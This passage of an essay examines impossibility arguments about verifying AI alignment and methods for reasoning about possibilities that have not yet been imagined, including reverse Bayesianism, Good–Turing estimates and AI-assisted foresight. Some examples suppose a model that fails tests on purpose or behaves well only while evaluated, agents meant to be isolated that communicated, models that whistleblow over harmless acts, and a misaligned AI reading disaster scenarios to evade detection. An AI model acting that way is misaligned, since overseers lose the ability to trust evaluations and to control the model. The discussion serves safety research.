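| Agarwal | Preprint | Alignment covers an open-ended range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can settle it |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Preprint | A general AI can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction |
| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | Peer-reviewed (*PNAS Nexus*, April 2026) | A general AI can run any program |

Agarwal wants a verifier to be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time). According to Agarwal, a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

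The main example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a cutoff. The system counts as aligned if its cutoff is at most 0.05. A system with a cutoff of 0.04 is aligned and one with a cutoff of 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for numbers between the two cutoffs. A tester who tries no number in that range can't tell the two systems apart, and there will be gaps between the tested numbers however many the tester tries.

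This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but anyone who can open the program can read the cutoff and settle the matter. The proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the system's answers to test inputs, although Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself. People can also read every number in a real neural network, but they usually don't know what the numbers will do together. Better methods might reduce this practical obstacle.

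Rice's theorem applies to programs that can use unlimited memory. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed limits on how much text they can take in and how precisely they store numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. For these models Agarwal relies on the fact that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Particular networks may still be easy to verify.

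In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 middle units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast, sound verifier could certify this for up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it isn't clear that the property held everywhere.

Gumbau Mezquita, replying to Melo and colleagues, grants that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But he objects that a guarantee for one system doesn't carry over to whatever it turns into. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no program can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, so no method can certify safety across all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying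 system, whether its next change will preserve a given safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the cat detector can rewrite everything except its last step, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. Its behaviour could keep changing forever, and the guarantee would still hold. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that some modifications turn a safe system into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly count the protected last step as a sacrifice of generality. Whether that sacrifice matters to users depends on the system.

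He also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs a supervisor. But a supervisor can require the other system to prove that its changes are safe. The program that checks those proofs can be short and simple, even if finding the proofs takes great ability.

Of the three, the peer-reviewed paper draws the conclusion that goes furthest beyond its proof. The proof, in the *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, describes an AI agent that simulates an arbitrary program and whose answers eventually stop changing if and only if the program halts. No general method can therefore decide whether such an agent's answers will stop changing. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend this result to every agent based on a language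 model and conclude that steering AI behaviour is impossible.

But a question that nobody can decide for every system can still have the answer "yes" for a particular one. An AI could be aligned even if no general method could prove it, and people might be able to prove it for an AI they had designed with the proof in mind.

The paper recommends a mixture of competing AI agents with different goals, so that none dominates. The supplement argues that the chance of all of them turning harmful falls exponentially with their number. If three independent agents each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, for example, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But copies of one model, or models with similar training, may fail together, and agents meant to be isolated may communicate, as those in METR's report did. The paper's experiments tracked how agents changed their opinions in ten ethical debates.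 They show that some models are easier to sway than others, but they don't test the theorem.

### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a machine mathematician?

Other arguments conclude that some kinds of machine mind cannot exist. Those that name a particular ability have a poor record. Fox mentions past claims that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas published the most famous such argument based on a theorem, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards.

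Lucas and Penrose start from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system F that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, there is a true sentence, usually called G(F), that F cannot prove. G(F) amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose that a human mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some such F. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true, because if F proved it, F would have proved something false. So the mathematician can do something that F can't. Lucas and Penrose conclude that no formal system, and so no computer program, is equivalent to a human mathematician.

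The argument goes wrong where the mathematician "sees" that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe the mathematician's own reasoning, and people can't establish that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and learned that it contained a contradiction only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. In 1995 David Chalmers argued that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are machines.

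The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that this kind of limit applies to people as well as machines, using the sentence "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't mean Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else.

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Human mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and a machine could do the same. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine can't be intelligent if we expect it to be infallible. Panigrahy and Sharan distance their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and claim only that people who trust a particular system can solve some problems that it can't.

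### Is a human-like mind too hard to learn from data?

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that engineers could not in practice use machine learning to find a program with a human-like mind. They accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that such a program could exist. Others, such as Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, argue for the much stronger claim that no algorithm could ever be generally intelligent.

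The theorem assumes favourable conditions for the engineers. They have error-free samples of human behaviour in all sorts of situations and can use any learning method. To succeed, they need only produce a program, below a certain size, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance, so the theorem can't be dismissed for demanding perfection.

The proof relies on a related problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. You receive samples of data and must decide whether some short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If an efficient method existed for learning human-like behaviour, you could give it the samples and test whether the program it produced did better than chance. That would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

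Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later that year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Hirahara's problem includes data from every possible source, and some of it is extremely hard to learn from. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on data from humans. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to factor every 600-digit number, but it is easy to find a factor of one that ends in 0. Human behaviour may also have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the worst case.

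This is like mistaking a result about all programs for a result about one, except that the confusion here is about sources of data. NP-hardness also describes how the work grows as problems get larger without limit, so it doesn't determine how much work is needed for a mind of human size. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for how every learning system favours some patterns over others before it sees any data.

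Children face a version of the same task. They learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, because evolution has given them brains that favour the right sorts of pattern. Those brains show that a suitable learning system can exist, but not that engineers can find one quickly, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them. The theorem gives no estimate of how long it would take to find another.

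## How should one reason when the list of possibilities is known to be incomplete?

Impossibility theorems remove very few entries from a list of possible AI systems, and they don't help find the missing ones. People who plan for AI therefore have to work from a list that is probably incomplete. The usual way to revise the probabilities on such a list is Bayesian updating, which works well as long as the list includes the true hypothesis.

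### Why evidence can't add a hypothesis

In Bayesian updating, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to whatever has just happened. You then divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1 again:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Imagine that testers give a language model ten equally difficult hacking tasks. The model fails the five tasks whose prompts mention an evaluation and succeeds at the five whose prompts don't. The testers have two explanations in mind. Either the model is weak and succeeds at 20% of such tasks, or it is erratic and succeeds at 50%.

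| Explanation | Probability before | Probability it gave to these results | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Erratic | 20% | 0.001 | 70% |

The testers conclude that the model is probably erratic, without considering that it might fail on purpose when it recognises a test. If they had given that explanation a 1% chance, and expected such a model to behave this way on nine tasks out of ten, the same results would have raised its probability to about 93%. But evidence can't raise the probability of an explanation that was never on the list, because there is no starting probability to multiply. It also can't help if someone considers the explanation but gives it a probability of exactly zero, since zero times anything is zero.

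The division also hides how poorly both explanations fit. Each made these results very unlikely, yet the final probabilities add up to 100% however badly every hypothesis did. A low probability isn't a sufficient warning, because an erratic model has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any exact sequence of ten successes and failures. The testers should worry because the failures match the wording of the prompts, but somebody has to notice that. They can't avoid the problem by starting with every hypothesis that a program could express, because Putnam's argument implies that no program can fully carry out that method.

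In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model what people do when none of their hypotheses can explain what they see. One of their examples is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began breeding cobras to collect it, many escaped, and the cobra population rose, which the governor's original beliefs could not explain. In the model, a person in this position has a back-up set of beliefs for every possible observation, including those she currently thinks impossible, and switches to the relevant set when her first beliefs fail.

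This describes how someone reacts to a surprise, but not how she would reason if she expected one. Halpern and colleagues treat the back-up beliefs as the theorist's account of her behaviour, and she need not know she has them. The theorist is better placed than she is, because the model's set of possible causal explanations is finite and fixed from the start.

Some people never get the surprise, as in the other example, an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day to make the sun rise. The tribe has never skipped a day, so it has never learned that the sun would rise anyway. Testers whose prompts always mentioned an evaluation would be in the same position, because they would never see how the model behaved when the prompt didn't mention one.

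### Making room for a new entry

When somebody thinks of a missing hypothesis, the old probabilities have to shrink to make room for it. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, known as reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same.

Suppose you assign A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. You then become aware of C and assign it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the other two, so A gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A is still one and a half times as likely as B. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because this rule adds a possibility and scales down the rest, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating eliminates possibilities and scales up the rest. If you later ruled out C, ordinary updating would take you back to 0.6 and 0.4.

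Sometimes a person discovers a distinction within an old hypothesis rather than a new rival to it. If A turns out to come in two forms, the rule is to divide its 0.6 between them and leave B unchanged. The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new entry should get in either case. You have to judge whether C should get 0.2 or 0.02.

The rule is sensible when thinking of C has no bearing on the choice between A and B. But the philosopher Anna Mahtani argued in 2021 that it sometimes does, as did Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had never thought of. This should make you less confident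 of an affair relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses changes.

The same thing can happen in safety testing. A company might think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, then give it a test that it expects every safe model but only 10% of dangerous ones to pass. If the model passes, the probability that it is safe rises to about 91%. Then someone points out that dangerous models may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. If half of them would do this, and the others would still pass 10% of the time, 55% of dangerous models would pass, and the probability that this one is safe falls to about 65%. Reverse Bayesianism would have left the probability of safety at 91% and divided the other 9% between dangerous models that recognise tests and those that don't.

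Someone who wants to keep the rule can apply it to the probabilities from before the test and then work through the evidence again. This gives the right answer here, since the company still starts at 50% and ends at 65%. But it requires people to remember what evidence they relied on and to reconsider how strongly it supports each hypothesis. Keeping the old ratios is therefore a reasonable default only when the new idea doesn't change what the old evidence means.

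### Can anyone know that something is missing?

Reverse Bayesianism is about what to do after thinking of something new. Karni and Vierø (2017) extended their theory to people who expect that to happen. Such a person judges an action by its describable consequences plus one consequence she can't describe:

value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + q·u*

Each p is the probability of a known consequence, and each u is how good or bad that consequence would be. The last term covers the unknown, where q is the probability of meeting it and u* is its value to her. A negative u* means she fears the unknown, and a high u* means she is excited about it.

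For example, suppose a laboratory director can run an unfamiliar system whose known consequences are worth 10 on average, or a familiar one worth 8 with no surprises. If she gives an unknown consequence of the unfamiliar system a 5% chance (q = 0.05) and a value of u*, the two options are equally attractive when 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × u* = 8, so u* = −30. If she chooses the familiar system, she must think that the unknown is worse than −30 or that its chance is above 5%, but we can't tell which from this one choice. The theory describes how a consistent person would act on her attitude to the unknown, but it doesn't supply the right values for q and u*.

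Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that a rational person cannot even know whether her list is complete. He represents all possibilities as a set of states of the world. He assumes that whatever a person knows is true, and that if one event implies another, she knows the second whenever she knows the first. Here, "the known part" means the states her knowledge reaches, and "the gap" means the rest.

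1. If she knew about the gap, the first assumption would place that knowledge inside the gap.
2. The gap is part of the whole set of states, so the second assumption would place the same knowledge inside the known part.
3. The gap and the known part don't overlap, so she can have no such knowledge.

This shows directly that she can't know there is a gap. Rathke adds that reflecting on her own ignorance turns up nothing whether or not there is a gap, so she can't tell the two cases apart. Learning something new doesn't help much, because it proves only that her previous list was incomplete, and the new item may have been the last one missing.

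People usually plan on the basis of what is probable, though, rather than only what they strictly know. If every earlier list of AI's abilities turned out to be incomplete, that is a good reason to bet that the current one is too.

Other people may also be aware of things that she isn't. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, study what happens when two people describe the world with different concepts. One describes oil prices in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, or 15 dollars. The second person mentions a price between 500 and 700 yuan, which is 75 to 105 dollars. The first can't express that range exactly, but can say that it includes everything from 80 to 100 dollars and nothing outside 70 to 110. If the first person gives those two ranges probabilities of 30% and 45%, the probability of the second person's statement must lie between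 them.

Now suppose that the second person says the price will be below 200 yuan and is allowing for negative prices, which oil briefly had in 2020. The first person has never imagined a negative price, so the only term in their language broad enough to include the statement is an extra symbol, which Guerdjikova and colleagues define as everything the person is aware of and possibly more. This symbol can't be divided into smaller possibilities beyond those the language already expresses, and it may have no opposite. A person who lacks a concept altogether may therefore have no useful upper limit on a probability, while someone whose concepts are only coarser can still set limits.

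### An unknown theory of consciousness

Some researchers who estimate whether AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have experiences, have had to decide how to handle theories that nobody has proposed yet. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, January 2026) combined 13 existing views of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are looser ideas, such as the view that a thing is probably conscious if it resembles a living organism. Experts judged how likely a system was to have each of 206 features that might count as evidence, such as internal representations of itself. The researchers calculated a result under each view and averaged them, giving more weight to views that a panel of 13 consciousness experts found plausible.

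The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. Overall, it was 0.433 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they weren't. An ordinary update on that ratio would lower a starting probability of 50% to about 30%.

An average of this kind assumes that the 13 views cover every possibility, and Shiller and colleagues admit that they don't. They considered reserving some probability for an unknown theory, a proposal they attribute to Jeff Sebo and Robert Long (2025). They rejected it because they didn't know what probability such a theory should start with or what it would predict about any system. They also think that general views will capture many of the missing theories. For example, if the real basis of consciousness is some undiscovered feature of brains, similarity to living things may be the best available guide to which systems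 have it.

Their objection is strong, but leaving out the unknown theory also amounts to an assumption about it. Suppose it deserves a weight of 20%, and the known views give a 30% chance that a model is conscious. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 30%, plus 0.2 times the probability the unknown theory would give. That probability could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total could be anywhere from 24% to 44%. Leaving the unknown theory out gives 30%, the same as including it and assuming it agrees with the average of the others. This has the same effect as the error in the fault-tree experiments, where people moved most of the missing probability to the branches they could see.

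Shiller and colleagues suggest in a footnote generating a random stand-in for the unknown theory each time the model runs, by choosing which features count as evidence and how strongly. That would show how much the result changes when different existing features are selected. But the stand-in couldn't represent a theory that depends on a feature missing from the model, which is the case that matters most here.

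Whether to include the unknown theory also depends on the decision at hand. Sebo and Long argue that a system with even a small chance of being conscious, around one in a thousand, deserves some moral consideration. If the unknown theory had a weight of 10% and gave a system a 2% chance of being conscious, it would contribute 0.2%, which exceeds that threshold even if every known theory put the chance at zero. But the unknown theory makes no predictions, so there is equally little reason to deny a pocket calculator the same 2%. Including the theory can make us less certain about every system without helping us decide which ones to worry about. It therefore seems better to report the known theories' result with a range for what they may have missed than to add an invented number to the average.

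### Counting the surprises so far

People sometimes have better evidence for the size of the catch-all than their own intuition. If they have a record of past events, they can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 12 of 100 reported AI incidents are of kinds seen only once, the estimate is 12/100, or 12%.

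This works because each incident in the record can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 99. It would be new only if none of the others were of its kind, which is true of 12 of the 100. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind should therefore be about 12%. With so few incidents, the estimate is uncertain by several percentage points, but it doesn't require anyone to describe the missing kinds.

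Good and George Toulmin extended the method in 1956 to predict how many new kinds a longer period will bring. If the new period has t times as many incidents as the old one, the expected number is

t·N₁ − t²·N₂ + t³·N₃ − …

where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. Say that 12 kinds appeared once, 8 appeared twice and 4 appeared three times, while the other 60 incidents belonged to a few very common kinds. Fifty more incidents, which makes t one half, should then bring about 6 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 new kinds. The formula becomes unreliable once the new period is longer than the old one.

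Both estimates assume that future incidents come from the same stable process as past ones and don't influence each other. AI incidents may violate both assumptions. Companies release new models every few months and give them new tools, so a record of chatbots making false statements in 2023 would have been a poor guide to what AI agents would do in 2026. Incidents also cluster, because people copy successful attacks and many products use the same model. If reporters look hardest for problems they already know about, new kinds will be missing from the record and the estimates will be too low.

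The estimate also depends on how finely people divide incidents into kinds. Someone who files a fake video and a fake voice message under "impersonation" will count fewer kinds seen only once than someone who separates them. And the estimate treats every new kind alike, whether it is a curious bug or a disaster.

Even so, people can check the method against the past by applying it to one year's incidents and comparing the estimate with the share of new kinds among the next year's. If the estimates are consistently too low, that is evidence that the process is changing, and the average shortfall gives a rough idea of how much to add to future estimates.

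### Imagining disasters on purpose

People can also make the catch-all smaller by lengthening the list. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that institutions do this routinely by writing detailed stories about AI disasters and asking insurance experts to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They offer this as a remedy for the Lucretius problem, named after the Roman poet who observed that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one.

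Their precedent comes from terrorism insurance. The United States government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, and the wind spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. This is specific enough for insurers to count the properties they cover and the workers who would need medical care, without having to decide whether anyone will carry out such an attack.

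Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. In each round of their procedure, one group writes a story, which moves a disaster from the unimagined category to the imagined one. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how often the disaster would happen (λ) and the average loss each time (ξ). The expected loss per year is λ × ξ, and the sum over all observed and imagined disasters is the total risk that people can estimate.

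They then compare this total with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate, but who notices a given imagined risk with probability π anyway. On average that analyst's error is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose a disaster happens once in fifty years and costs $10 billion, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of noticing this possibility will, on average, underestimate the risk by $150 million a year.

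The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the real risk. The model allows underwriters to misjudge the size of a loss as long as their errors average out to zero. If discussing an unlikely disaster makes it seem more likely, as Slovic and colleagues found for other hazards, the errors may all go in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues address this partly by separating the writers from the underwriters, so that a calmer underwriter can give almost no weight to an anxious writer's story about the end of the world. They also consider the case in which the underwriters are anxious too and a regulator bans something harmless as a result.

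For simplicity, the model also assumes that people never forget what they have observed or imagined, that events never move back to an earlier group, and that each round of speculation is independent of the others. Disasters are assumed to arrive at random at a constant average rate, whatever has happened before. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks are more likely to come in bursts after someone finds a new weakness, and that a power grid failure could cause other failures. They expect speculation to remain useful in these cases, though the calculations would have to change.

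A more serious difficulty is that an AI might read the stories. If a badly aligned system knew what people were prepared to detect, it might do something nobody had written about, so some of the speculation may have to stay secret. Secrecy would make it harder for institutions to learn from each other.

The calculation still leaves out the disasters nobody has imagined. Each new story reduces their number by one, but people don't know how many are left, and new technology may add others faster than writers can imagine them. An institution with a thousand stories might also become overconfident because a thousand looks like a lot. Writers can only tell stories with existing concepts, so the procedure is better suited to finding new disasters than new kinds of mind.

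### Simulated participants, experts and laypeople

Writing stories by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to produce ideas in bulk. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* with a brainstorming method called the Futures Wheel. Participants write a subject in the centre of a page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They then ask the same question of each answer, adding rings of consequences around the subject. The researchers used three rounds to look for systemic risks, which are risks that could spread widely through society.

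The researchers chose four uses of AI. A chatbot companion already exists, a talking toy for children was in early release, and a griefbot that imitates a dead relative was in small trials. The fourth, an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying, was only an idea. For each use, six copies of a language model generated ideas separately. The researchers gave each copy a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because in a trial run without this variety, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks. They ran the whole process 30 times for each use and merged duplicate risks.

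They also asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to fill in a Futures Wheel, some alone and some with an AI that could suggest ideas.

| Who produced the risks | Different risks per use of AI |
|---|---|
| Simulated participants | 27 to 47 |
| Experts alone | 7 to 17 |
| Laypeople alone | 14 to 20 |
| Experts with AI help | 23 to 32 |
| Laypeople with AI help | 13 to 23 |

Other experts, who didn't know the source of the risks, judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic. Seven specialists the researchers interviewed put the figure at about 75%. The share was usually between 12% and 43% for people working alone, although one group of experts reached 100%. For people with AI help, it was between 43% and 63%. The simulated participants had an advantage because their instructions defined a systemic consequence and asked for one. They produced entries such as courts overloaded with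 lawsuits about griefbots.

Quantity and scale are different from novelty. The experts rated how far they agreed that each risk was novel, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the simulated participants' risks ranged from 2.64 for the chatbot to 2.99 for the griefbot, all below the midpoint of 3. Ratings for originality were slightly higher, up to 3.24. One specialist set aside a risk about data breaches because it applied to "anything with AI".

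The specialists also added 19 risks that the simulated participants had missed. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused and the information never reached a school or the police. Another thought the assisted-dying app could create a grey market in drugs. They also mentioned electronic waste from discarded toys. Environmental effects had been almost entirely absent from the simulated participants' answers, whichever model the researchers used, so the participants' six different attitudes to AI evidently didn't prevent them from sharing blind spots.

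The number of new items levelled off after about 20 runs. Fröhling and colleagues take this as a sign that 30 runs gave a good balance between variety and repetition. By the Good–Turing estimate, if hardly any items have appeared only once, another run of the same model with the same instructions will probably add little. But the estimate can't measure how many risks this model would never mention. There may be many, as the specialists' 19 additions show.

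### Models that search for abilities

The Futures Wheel begins with a use of AI that someone has already described, so it can find unexpected consequences but not unexpected abilities. In 2025 Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune developed Automated Capability Discovery, a method that looks for abilities directly. One language model invents tasks for another, which may be a copy of itself. The first model receives earlier tasks and their results, then generates a different task and a way to score the answer. The method discards tasks that are too similar to earlier ones. It produced thousands of tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of broader abilities and weaknesses.

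This helps fill the gaps in ordinary tests. A model can invent more tasks in a day than a human team could in a year, and some of them will reveal strengths or failures that nobody thought to look for. Lu, Hu and Clune also compared the automatic scores with people's judgments and found that the two usually agreed.

Later in 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that searches for worrying behaviour in a similar way. A researcher writes a short instruction, one model follows it in long conversations with the model under test, and a third model grades the transcripts. In Anthropic's first trials, some models tried to report a company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. People already had the concept of whistleblowing, but they might not have written a test for whistleblowing about harmless acts.

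Most of what these methods find is new in this limited sense. The scientist has to describe each task in words and specify what counts as a good answer, so existing concepts can describe every ability it finds. A scientist that is a copy of the model under test may also share its blind spots. Tasks can seem different only because their subjects differ, such as writing a poem about rain and writing one about snow.

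An automated search is more likely to find a new kind of ability if researchers ask the scientist to forecast the result of each task and then study the forecasts that were badly wrong. A model that unexpectedly solved one group of unrelated-looking puzzles while failing easier ones might be using a distinction that people had missed. Researchers would still have to work out what the puzzles had in common. Schut and colleagues took a similar approach with AlphaZero, looking for chess concepts that nobody had described in advance.

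### Preparing for something nobody has described

Some preparation has to work for things that aren't on the list, however long it becomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss nine kinds of challenge that advanced AI could bring, including new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and the treatment of digital minds, and add "unknown unknowns" as a tenth. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

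To show what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first test of an atomic bomb comes only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If people still took as long to understand each development, they would have far less time to add it to their lists of possibilities before having to act. The forecast of a century's progress in a decade may be wrong, but progress at three times the present speed would cause a milder version of the same problem.

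Some measures that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend don't depend on knowing what is coming. They suggest, for example, building AI tools that help groups make decisions, and spreading data centres across several democratic countries so that nobody can easily take control of them all. A hospital can similarly keep spare beds without knowing which disease will fill them, but the beds are useful because doctors already know roughly what sick people need. A general reserve of money, skilled people or computing power is likewise most useful against surprises that resemble past ones, and somebody has to notice a surprise before anyone can use the reserve to respond.
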